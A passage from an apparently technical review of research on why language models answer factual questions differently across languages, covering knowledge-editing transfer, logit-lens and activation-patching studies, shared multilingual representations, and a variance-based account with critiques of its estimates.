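Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues did this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) with CLIKE, a set of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three wordings of each question. For each language, they selected 500 facts that a model answered correctly, edited the model to give a plausible wrong answer about one of them, and asked about the same fact in every language. They measured sharing as the percentage of successful edits that carried over to other languages. The table gives results for Mistral-7B with ROME, a method that edits a single layer.

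| Language of the edit | English | French | Russian | Ukrainian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | 42 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| French | 70 | 69 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Russian | 26 | 20 | 52 | 45 | 1 |
| Chinese | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 35 |

Edits in Chinese hardly affected any other language, as the separate-stores view predicts. Edits in French carried over to English about as often as to other French wordings, which is very hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view. The other models showed the same broad grouping by script.

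Languages agreed on facts much more often than they shared representations of them. In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with a different script 36 percent of the time on average, but only 8.4 percent of edits carried over. For Mistral and languages with the same script, the figures were 54.7 and 37.6 percent. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers do not imply a shared representation. However, the two percentages are not quite comparable, because even within one language many edits do not carry over to other wordings.

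They also estimated how much full sharing between languages would improve accuracy. On average, four models got 42.5 percent of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6 percent in their best language and 11.8 percent across all 13. Full sharing would raise accuracy in the best language by about 15 points, or a little over half. The paper's abstract gives the gain as up to 150 percent, apparently because 42.5 is about 150 percent *of* 27.6. Even the smaller figure is probably too high, because a fact counted as known if the model got it right in any of three wordings. With 13 languages, the model had up to 39 chances at each fact and would get some right by luck.

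### What a failed edit shows

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, draw a stronger conclusion from editing experiments, suggesting that Llama 3 8B stores Chinese and English knowledge in "disjoint subspaces". They wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese, matched them with English versions, and compared how edits in each language changed the model's weights. The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding them gave nearly the same change as editing in both languages at once.

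"Disjoint" seems too strong, because about half of the neurons that changed most in the analyzed layer were the same for both languages. The angle between the two languages' edits also needs a baseline. If edits made from two English wordings of the same fact were nearly perpendicular too, the angle would be little evidence that each language stores the fact separately.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why edits fail to carry over. In methods such as ROME, the edited layer turns a vector for the subject, called the key, into a vector that helps produce the answer, called the value. An English edit adds a change $r_1$ to the value for the English key. The Hindi key for the same subject is different, so a Hindi question receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of that change. An edit made directly in Hindi would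 have added a different change, $r_2$. If $r_2$ is split into a part along $r_1$, equal to $\gamma r_1$, and a perpendicular part $r_2^{\perp}$, the relative size of the shortfall is

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, $\alpha$ was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and 0.03 for Hindi, so little of an English edit transferred to those languages. But the second term accounted for more than 90 percent of the shortfall in all four languages tested (own calculation from the paper's averages). Verma and colleagues then trained the model to give the same subject similar representations in different languages. This raised $\alpha$ for Hindi to 0.62, but the success rate of edits in Hindi rose only from 49.6 to 50.2 percent, and in German it fell from 72.6 to 61.2 percent.

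The perpendicular part was about as large for German as for Hindi, although German is much closer to English. This suggests that this part comes at least partly from how the editing method computes its changes, not only from separate storage. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out shared representations, and that the layer an editor changes need not be the one where the model retrieves the fact.

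Other work casts more general doubt on using edits to find where a model stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to change. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier research had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) as the place where it represents truthfulness. Editing those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did, but editing 16 randomly chosen heads worked as well in many cases. The experiment tested only truthfulness, but the same could easily be true of facts.

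An edit that fails to spread to other languages is weak evidence for separate stores. The edit may have linked one wording to the wrong answer without changing the original record. Even within English, a third of the successful edits to Mistral did not carry over to other wordings, and nobody supposes that the model has a separate store for each wording. An edit that does spread to another language is better evidence of a shared store, but it is not conclusive. English and French often spell the subject and the answer identically, so the edit may have changed what the model outputs after a certain string of letters, in either language.

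### Correct answers without a local source

Recording neuron activity gives a more direct look inside a model, though it shows only what is active. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, recorded which 50 neurons in mBERT stood out most when it answered a question correctly, and compared them across 30 languages. On average, two languages shared about 19 of the 50 (own calculation from the reported overlap of 0.24). Two random sets would share almost none. The pattern varied by fact. For a question about where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German activated similar neurons, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. Active neurons may reflect the words of the answer as much as the fact, so these results are only suggestive evidence that languages either keep separate copies of a fact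 or share one.

In a better test from the same paper, Zhao and colleagues searched the Wikipedia editions mBERT had learned from for passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. In several languages, including Afrikaans and Albanian, the model correctly answered questions for which they found no such passage in that language's edition. Many of these answers were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D or that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean, but others were not, such as that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. The search could miss a fact that Wikipedia put in other words or in a table, but this is unlikely to explain every case.

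A strict version of the separate-stores view cannot explain such answers. It also does not easily explain the experiment described earlier, in which a model answered some questions in Persian after researchers had removed the relevant Persian text, or the results of more controlled tests with new facts. There is now considerable evidence that a model's middle layers represent the same meaning similarly in different languages, which the view does not predict either.

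A looser version of this view remains possible, in which models learn most facts separately in languages as far apart as English and Chinese but share much of what they learn between closely related languages. Some knowledge could still cross between distant languages if the model can translate the question internally and consult the other store. Kang and Kim's results are compatible with this. When they told Gemini to think in Korean but answer in English, its accuracy on the English versions of the Korean questions rose from 67.6 to 69.3 percent, still far below the 78.1 percent it achieved in Korean. But if a model can sometimes reach its Korean knowledge from an English question, a wrong English answer does not show that the model lacks the fact, because it may have failed to reach it.

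## The view that the store is shared and the answer is lost on the way in or out

A model could also store each fact only once and still answer differently in different languages. It might fail to retrieve the fact when asked in one language, or retrieve it and then fail to express it in the language of the question. In the second case, the correct answer should be detectable inside the model even when its output is wrong. In both cases, a small change to the model's internal vectors should recover the correct answer.

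*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-2-7B, a model with 32 layers, is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The first few layers mostly process the Chinese wording. From about layer 9, the vector at the last position reflects that the question is about a capital, much as it would for the English question. From about layer 12, the answer takes shape, and the word that best matches the vector is the English "Ottawa". From about layer 28, the model turns this into Chinese, but it outputs 多伦多 (Toronto).

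### Reading a middle layer as words

Researchers see "Ottawa" in the middle of the model with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally scores each token *t* by multiplying the last layer's vector by a fixed vector $u_t$ for that token. The logit lens does the same with the vector $h^{(j)}$ from an earlier layer *j*:

$$z_t^{(j)} = u_t \cdot h^{(j)}$$

The highest-scoring token is roughly what the model would say if it stopped at that layer.

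Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read off the probability of each. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur". The model correctly produced 花, but its middle layers gave "flower". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word was then more probable until about layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten.

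The lens shows only tokens, and it misses anything in the vector that doesn't affect the next token's score. Wendler and colleagues found that the middle-layer vectors pointed mostly in directions that have little effect on token scores. "Flower" may therefore be only the closest token to something that is not an English word.

### Copying a vector from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests how a vector affects a model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from the first run into the same layer of the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied vector contained information that the later layers use.

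In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied a vector between two translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. They took the vector at the last position of the book prompt and put it into the lemon prompt at the same layer. When they did this at any layer up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it gave "limone", Italian for lemon, and at later layers it gave "libro", Italian for book. The output language was thus settled several layers before the word itself.

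They then tested whether a concept can be separated from its language. Suppose the vector for a concept *C* in language $\ell$ is a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$. Averaging the vectors for "book" from *k* languages gives

$$z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

which leaves the concept intact and blurs only the language. If concept and language were entangled, the average should be a muddle. Dumas and colleagues averaged over prompts with five different input languages and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word with a higher probability than when they used a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The result held in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only for simple concepts, mostly things one could draw.

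Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied patching to factual questions. They copied the vector at the last position of an English prompt into a prompt in one of ten other languages.

| English prompt | Spanish prompt | Output after copying | What the copied vector contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is | The official language of France is | París (in Spanish) | The relation, "capital of" |
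| France's capital is | The capital of Germany is | Berlin (in English) | The relation and the output language |

The first outcome occurred when Fierro and colleagues copied from middle layers, and the second when they copied from somewhat later layers, just before the model produced the answer. In both cases the subject came from the Spanish prompt, so an instruction built from English words could retrieve a fact from the Spanish representation of Germany. They conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that the final step, extracting the answer, is not.

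This pattern appeared in XGLM and EuroLLM, which continue text as Llama does. In mT5, which has a separate component for reading the input, relation and language arrived in about the same layers. The order also differs from that in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, where language came first. Fierro and colleagues' explanation for this difference is that the last vector encodes the task, and the output language is central to the task in a translation prompt.

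Their study included only questions that the models answered correctly, so it describes how recall works when it succeeds. It also left out Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for XGLM and EuroLLM, because the models got too few answers right (XGLM had six usable facts in Japanese). The evidence for language-independent recall is thus missing for some of the languages in which recall is worst.

### Where right and wrong answers part

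Wang and colleagues studied errors directly, using a test called KLAR that they built from 2,619 facts in BMLAMA, the collection that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza used for RankC. KLAR covers 17 languages and 20 relations. Each question ends with "The answer is:", so that a model can answer by continuing the text. They dropped relations with several right answers, such as which countries share a border. They also scored the whole answer instead of its first token. In Chinese, "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same token, so scoring only that token would have marked BLOOM correct when it answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica".

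Researchers tested Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. In Llama 2, the overlap between correct answers was 87 percent for English and French but 62 percent for English and Chinese. In BLOOM, it was 54 percent for English and Chinese.

To find the stages of recall in Llama 2 and BLOOM, one study measured how similar the last token's vector was across languages, layer by layer, for three kinds of question pairs. When the questions asked about different relations, the similarity fell from about layer 9 in both models, which suggests that the models were processing the relation there. When the relation was the same but the answers differed, the similarity fell from layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, where the answer began to form. When the same question was asked in two languages, the similarity reached about 0.8 and stayed high until layer 28 in Llama 2 and layer 19 in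 BLOOM, which has 24 layers.

Wang and colleagues then examined the facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer rose toward the top of the ranking in the middle layers, just as it did when the model answered correctly. The wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers. Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama 2 ranked "Amsterdam" first before answering "La Haya" (The Hague). In Chinese, it gave Berlin instead of Bonn as the capital of West Germany.

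These errors, which Wang and colleagues call failures of language transition, don't look like translation errors. A translator given "Amsterdam" would not write "The Hague". Toronto, The Hague and Berlin are all plausible wrong answers to the questions, so the late layers seem to be still selecting among candidates, perhaps using associations specific to the language. Fierro and colleagues' finding that late layers help to extract the answer, and do so differently by language, also suggests this. If so, the late layers contain some language-specific knowledge, and the store is only partly shared.

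As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a linear shortcut,

$$f(h) = Wh + b$$

which maps a late vector *h*, from layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, directly to an estimate of the final one. They fitted one matrix *W* and one vector *b* per language, using 25 correctly answered questions per relation. The table gives average accuracy across languages, in percent.

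| Method | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 25 questions per relation | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Translating the word the lens shows at the shortcut's layer | 13.9 | 15.7 |

The shortcut also raised agreement between languages. The test included the questions used for fitting, but they can't explain the gain because the model already answered them correctly. The shortcut was fitted only to correct answers of certain kinds, such as countries and religions, so some of the gain may come from learning what kinds of words count as answers.

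The net gain is about 16 percent of Llama 2's errors and 15 percent of BLOOM's (own calculation). Either the shortcut repairs late failures poorly or most errors arise earlier. The very low scores in the last row don't show which explanation is right, because by layer 30 Llama 2 has already begun to switch from English to the target language.

### Two points of failure

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tried to measure how many errors arise at each stage. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on their own set of about 480 facts in each of six languages, covering ten relations such as currencies, religions and musicians' instruments. The model answered 21.3 percent of the non-English questions correctly. For the wrong answers, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct English answer was the top token at layer 21 of 28. It was in 21.7 percent of cases, which they attribute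 to a failure to translate the answer back. They attribute the other 78.3 percent to a failure to engage the mechanism that the model uses to recall facts in English.

The division depends heavily on the layer. The correct English answer ranked first in 12 percent of the errors at layer 20 and 51 percent at layer 26 (own calculation from the paper's layer-by-layer counts). The 51 percent figure may be inflated, because a fragment of the English answer counted as a match. Still, failures to translate back could be much more common than 21.7 percent. The larger group also includes facts that the model may not know in any language. The model got 39 percent of the English questions in the test data wrong, so up to half of the non-English errors could concern facts that it can't recall in English either.

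The evidence that the two mechanisms exist is better. When Lu and colleagues asked the model just to translate the English answers, it got 56.1 percent right, far more than when it had to recall the facts. They also switched off the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. This clearly disrupted correct answers in other languages but hardly changed wrong ones, which suggests that the model uses the same heads across languages when it answers correctly and fails to use them when it answers wrongly.

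Lu and colleagues then designed a repair for each failure. The first, a translation vector, is the average internal vector during explicit translation minus the average during factual recall:

$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

Adding the first vector at a late layer pushes the model toward translating. The second, a recall vector, is the average vector from prompts that contain five solved examples, and it was added at layer 3. Neither vector is specific to a language or a relation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

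| Language | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

A model whose accuracy in Chinese rises from 2 to 42 percent without any new training must already have contained many of those answers. This is strong evidence against the view that models fail on Chinese questions because they lack the facts.

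These gains are weaker evidence that the model reached a store of English facts, because the recall vector also raised accuracy by 11 points in English, where there is no language barrier. Part of the vector's effect is probably to signal that the prompt calls for a short factual completion, which some of the original prompts left unclear. The Japanese prompt about elephants is already a complete sentence, "Elephants are biologically classified". One Spanish prompt asks in which language "Greek" was originally written, where the English prompt asks about the *Iliad*. The very low starting scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the size of the gains, may therefore partly reflect the prompts. All of these results come from one small model.

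### Is the shared space English?

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2 works with concepts biased toward English, meaning that the vector for a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花. Because English words appear in the middle layers, some researchers and journalists have drawn the less careful conclusion that models "think in English" and translate at the end.

The averaging experiment fits this description, since Dumas and colleagues got a usable concept from prompts that involved no English. But it doesn't rule out an English pivot, because if the model converted every input into an English representation, the average of the five would be English too.

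A better test is to change the training text. English made up about 31 percent of BLOOM's training text. When Wang and colleagues gave BLOOM questions in Chinese, the lens showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in the model's middle-to-upper layers. In Llama 2, the lens showed mostly English.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, went further and trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English at all. They trained similar models on five languages with English shares from 20 to 90 percent. To look inside, they used cross-layer transcoders, which are additional networks trained to reproduce part of each layer's computation with a large set of "features", few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to a particular meaning,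 or to a particular language. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's activity that occurs in language *l*, its multilingual score is

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

scaled to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature that is active in only one scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared space does not require English or any other dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture, though they also found that the other languages' features overlapped more with English ones as the share of English grew. Both sides of the dispute seem partly right, since models form a shared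 space whatever the mixture of languages, but a dominant language shifts that space toward its own features.

These models had at most 178 million parameters, though Harrasse and colleagues found the same curve in Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts concerned things like the four seasons and the days of the week, so the experiment shows that common meanings are shared but not that rare facts are.

### Languages that converge only partly

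Some languages enter the shared space more fully than others. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ran 1,000 questions in each of five languages through Llama-3-8B and plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. Japanese and Korean began far away and moved toward English in the middle layers, but never fully merged with it. The same happened in two other models.

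Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that move a sentence into and out of the shared space. A neuron here is a unit that, when active, adds a fixed vector to the model's current vector. They scored each neuron by how far it moved a sentence toward the center of the shared space or, in late layers, toward the center of the output language's own region, and called the top scorers transfer neurons. Switching off the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to the move into the shared space, about 0.2 percent of all neurons, largely removed the extra similarity between a Japanese or Korean sentence and its English translation.

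It also damaged factual answers. On questions the model had answered reasonably well, the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. It fell much less in Japanese (0.66 to 0.51) and Korean (0.64 to 0.58). Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

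This is the opposite of what one would expect if the neurons mainly moved distant languages into the shared space, since Dutch and Italian are closest to it. The neurons may instead do something the model needs in any language, in which case English answers should get worse too. Random neurons are also a weak comparison, because many may be inactive on a given question. The experiment shows that these neurons matter for answering, but it does not show that this is because they move vectors between languages.

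Harrasse and colleagues offer another reason the way in can be harder for some languages. They built their vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language, but it still split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first layers, up to layer 3, to reassemble them. When they fine-tuned the model on Arabic, German or Chinese, the last layers changed most. They see this as a sign that the model's weakness in these languages arises mostly on the way out.

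It is less clear when the shared space forms during training. Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models had no rise and fall in multilingual scores, so depth matters, but comparing different models doesn't show when the space forms within one. Researchers could check this directly with the published intermediate versions of OLMo, which Liu and colleagues used to follow factual recall.

### Facts that English does not have

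An English-centered recall mechanism does not easily explain why models named Rashed Al Shashai's country in Arabic but not in English, the case that opened the Background section. They can't have lost the answer while translating it out of English, because the question was in English. Gemini's better performance on Kang and Kim's Korean questions in Korean than in English raises the same problem on a larger scale. The shared-store view can still explain these failures if the model could not reach the stored fact from the English question, for instance because it did not connect the Latin spelling of a name with the Arabic one. But Lu and colleagues' repairs, which push every question toward the English route, would not obviously help there.

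A model could also have a shared space without a shared store. It might keep separate Spanish and English records about Germany and convert both into the same internal format before using them. Fierro and colleagues' experiment would then have the same result, since the English instruction would work on the Spanish record. Separate records would also explain why Ifergan and colleagues' edits in Chinese hardly affected other languages, although a single-layer edit could fail for other reasons.

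A model tends to be more accurate about a fact in languages whose text mentions that fact more often. This follows directly if each language has its own store of facts, but it could also happen with a shared store. A name that is rare in Korean text may be harder for the model to recognize in a Korean question, or to write in a Korean answer, even if the fact is stored only once.

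## The view that the model leans to the same answer with less confidence

A model could favor the right answer in both languages and still answer wrongly more often in the language where it is less sure, because models usually choose their answers partly by chance. The explanations so far instead treat a wrong answer in the target language as a sign that the fact was missing or out of reach. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, argue that lower confidence accounts for most of the cross-lingual gap. If so, majority voting, which means asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer, should close most of the gap.

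### Scattered guesses and unrelated guesses

Piratla and colleagues' main example is a question based on Hindi Wikipedia, "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the right answer, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model did not recognize the name in Hebrew, they would expect random guesses anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024, unrelated to 1992. They call such errors biased. If the model leaned weakly toward 1992, its guesses would scatter around that year, perhaps by 30 years either way, and the errors would be unbiased. "Unbiased" here means centered on the source-language answer, which can itself be wrong. When they drew a hundred answers, those in other languages varied widely, but their average was close to the Hindi answer.

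On this view, the model has the same preferences among answers in both languages but scales them differently. Each preference times the scale is a score, and the sampling formula from the Background, at a temperature of 1, turns the scores into probabilities. Take three possible answers with preferences 1, 0.5 and 0. At a scale of 6, as in a language where the model is confident, their probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. At a scale of 1.5, they are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The order is the same, and the lower scale has the same effect as quadrupling the sampling temperature. Two answers, one sampled in each language, match about 57 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 0.28, plus a negligible third term).

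Now suppose the model favors a different answer in the target language, so the first two probabilities in that language swap. The table shows how often the answers in the two languages match in each case, in percent (own calculation, ties broken at random).

| Answers combined per language | Same favorite | Different favorites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 29 |
| 10 | 85 | 13 |
| 100 | over 99 | under 1 |

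Voting raises agreement between languages if the model's most likely answer is the same in each language, and lowers it if the most likely answers differ. This prediction separates the new view from the others.

The paper's full model adds random noise to the scores and allows for both kinds of question. If the source-language scores have mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the target-language scores follow

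$$\pi\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_s/\tau,\ \eta\sigma^2 I) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_b,\ \sigma_b^2 I)$$

where $\tau$ and $\eta$ are at least 1. With probability $\pi$, the target language has the same preferences, but flatter and noisier. Otherwise it has unrelated preferences, $\mu_b$, with a different favorite. The aim of the study is to estimate $\pi$, the share of unbiased questions.

Piratla and colleagues state three propositions about this model. The first is that reducing the response variance makes the two languages agree less often when knowledge has not transferred. The second is that it makes them agree more often when the target answers are unbiased. The third is that, in the unbiased case, a model that is confident in the source language should also be fairly confident in the target language, so the gap should shrink as source confidence rises. The first proposition is only roughly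 true. If both languages in the example above have a scale of 1.5 and different favorites, they agree about 35 percent of the time, slightly more than under random guessing, because the third answer is the least likely in both. Agreement still falls to zero with enough votes.

### Ten answers per question

Piratla and colleagues ran their main tests on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and drew ten answers per question at each model's default temperature. They used ECLeKTic, whose questions come from articles in a single language's Wikipedia, and a version of the multiple-choice academic knowledge test MMLU that gives the answer options in a random mix of languages. On both, the difference between the source and target languages shrank steadily as they combined more answers. They estimated that about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions and 95 percent of the MMLU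 questions were unbiased.

They also looked separately at the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, which are easy to grade and make up about 18 percent of the total. On these questions, accuracy in the target languages rose as they combined more answers. With ten answers combined, the remaining difference from the source language was not statistically significant in three of four models.

The prediction about confidence also held. The more often a model gave its most common answer in the source language, the more often that answer matched its most common answer in the target language. Other views can also explain this pattern, since a fact that a model gives consistently in one language may also have appeared in its training data in others. ECLeKTic's choice of articles makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

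Some of the questions that stayed biased contained translation errors. In the Chinese version of one question, the "Rock Basement" festival was mistranslated as "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it had the right name.

### What the estimates measure

The 90 percent figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. ECLeKTic answers are free text, so Piratla and colleagues turned each one into a vector with a separate program, averaged the vectors for each language and measured the distance between the averages. They counted a question as unbiased if this distance was smaller with ten answers than with one. But averaging shrinks the distance even when the two languages favor different answers. If the answers have centers $m_s$ and $m_t$ and variances $V_s$ and $V_t$, the expected squared distance between averages of *n* independent answers is

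$$\lVert m_s-m_t\rVert^2+\frac{V_s+V_t}{n}$$

Only the second term depends on *n*, and it always falls as *n* grows. Suppose that the Hindi answer is always 1992 and the Hebrew answers have a standard deviation of 30 years. If the Hebrew answers center on 1992, averaging ten of them reduces the typical distance from 30 years to about 9. If they center on 1950, the distance still falls, from about 52 years to 43 (own calculation). The method would usually count both questions as unbiased. The paper's justification for the method is that the distance falls only when the error is unbiased. This is true of votes in the long run, but not of averages.

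The level at which the distance settles is more informative. The paper compares this level with a best possible value, the average distance between answers that a judge marked correct, and shows a margin of uncertainty around that value. The best possible value is above zero because the vectors also reflect language and wording. Reaching it would suggest that little bias remains, but the standard is lenient. Averaging removes some of the variation in wording, so two averages could be this close even if some of the answers behind them were wrong. Wrong answers of the right type may also be close to the correct one, as with Xing and colleagues' similarity scores.

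The MMLU estimate is meant to be the share of questions on which the favored option matches between the source and mixed versions after ten answers, but the paper describes a softened score, the difference between the highest probability in each version. A model that gave option A 90 percent in one version and option B 90 percent in the other would have a difference of zero, which counts as a perfect match. Unless the actual calculation differed from the description, the 95 percent figure reflects how similar the model's confidence is more than how often its answers match.

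The mixed-language test also covers only English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, which share a script, and the right answer is always among the options. Models can often recognize an answer they cannot produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order in which a text presents a fact, except when they could choose the answer from a list. The MMLU results therefore show at most that mixing European languages rarely changes which option a model picks. They are weak evidence of whether it can recall an Indian organization's founding year in Hebrew.

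The results for years avoid most of these problems and are the best evidence in the paper. But only about 70 of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a year, so a true gap of ten points could easily fail to reach statistical significance (own calculation).

Guesses that center on the right year also have a simpler explanation. A model that learned nothing about Kreeda Bharti in training can still infer from the name that it is a modern Indian organization, and sensible guesses about such an organization might well average near 1992. To rule this out, researchers could ask the model about invented organizations with similar names and check whether its guesses center on the same period.

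### Why temperature zero does not settle it

If a model's most likely answer were the same in both languages, setting the temperature to zero should make it give that answer in both, apart from small random variations in the computation. Piratla and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the year questions, and the answers in the source and target languages differed more. After combining answers, the average difference was 10.6 years at temperature zero and 8.8 at the default temperature, and accuracy in the target languages was 65 percent instead of 70. The researchers don't know why, but note that some providers silently replace a temperature of zero with a higher one.

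Another possible reason is that Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer *a* is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning *r* that could lead to it:

$$P(a)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(a\mid r)$$

At temperature zero, the model follows roughly one line of reasoning, and the most probable line may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one line with a probability of 0.3 leads to 1985, and seven lines, each with a probability of 0.1, lead to 1992. At temperature zero, the model might answer 1985 every time, while a vote over sampled answers would favor 1992. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting for this purpose. On school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

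At temperature zero, a model that answers at once gives its top answer, so lower confidence alone cannot explain extra errors in some languages. The models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested at this setting still made more errors in languages other than the country's own. Unless those models reasoned at length first, their top answers must have differed between languages. They are older and mostly much smaller than recent models, so the lower-confidence explanation may still fit recent models better.

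### Voting and translation as remedies

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce the variance within a single prompt. In one method, they added five translations of the question, leaving out any in the source language's script because those could give away the original name. In the other, the model translated the question into one random language, then answered. The table shows how often, in percent, each model was right in both the source and a target language. They call this the transfer score, but it corresponds to ECLeKTic's overall score.

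| Model | Question alone | Five translations added | Model translates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.1 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6 | 11.5 | 14.9 |

Adding translations narrowed the gap. The difference between source and target accuracy fell from 12.2 to 6.2 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7.8 to 4.6 in GPT-5. Having the model translate first mostly gave larger gains, but it also improved answers in the source language, and GPT-5's gap grew to 11.2 points. These differences are uncertain by several points.

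The gains probably do not come only from lower variance. A translation also gives the model another spelling of the name and another way to recall the fact. If averaging explained the gains, three translations should help more than one, but going from one to three brought no consistent improvement when the model wrote the translations itself.

Voting on repeated answers to an unchanged question is a cleaner test. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* reports such a test on facts from Ifergan and colleagues' CLIKE collection. A single answer, with reasoning in the language of the question, was right 62.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote over 13 such answers was right 61.2 percent of the time. Voting narrowed the gap between English and Japanese only from 20.0 to 16.7 points and the gap between English and Arabic only from 20.5 to 19.1, while the gap between English and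 Hebrew widened. When the model chose which language to reason in, a vote over 13 answers was right 75.0 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence against the idea that most errors are scatter around the right answer. For about 15 percent of the questions, the right answer came up at least once among the 13 but lost the vote, and for another 24 percent it never came up. Voting on free text can go wrong when the same name is spelled several ways, which may hide some of the benefit. CLIKE's facts are also better known than ECLeKTic's, so both studies could be right about their own questions.

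### Scatter as a sign of weak access

High variance may itself be a result of failing to reach a fact. A model that only half recognizes a name gets a weak signal from it, and a weak signal produces flat preferences. The possible mechanism in Piratla and colleagues' appendix has much the same implication. It treats the internal representation of a question as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the language, $r_\ell$ in the source language and $r_{\ell'}$ in the target. Under their assumptions, the target answers have an additional variance of

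$$\sigma^2\lVert r_{\ell'}-r_\ell\rVert^2$$

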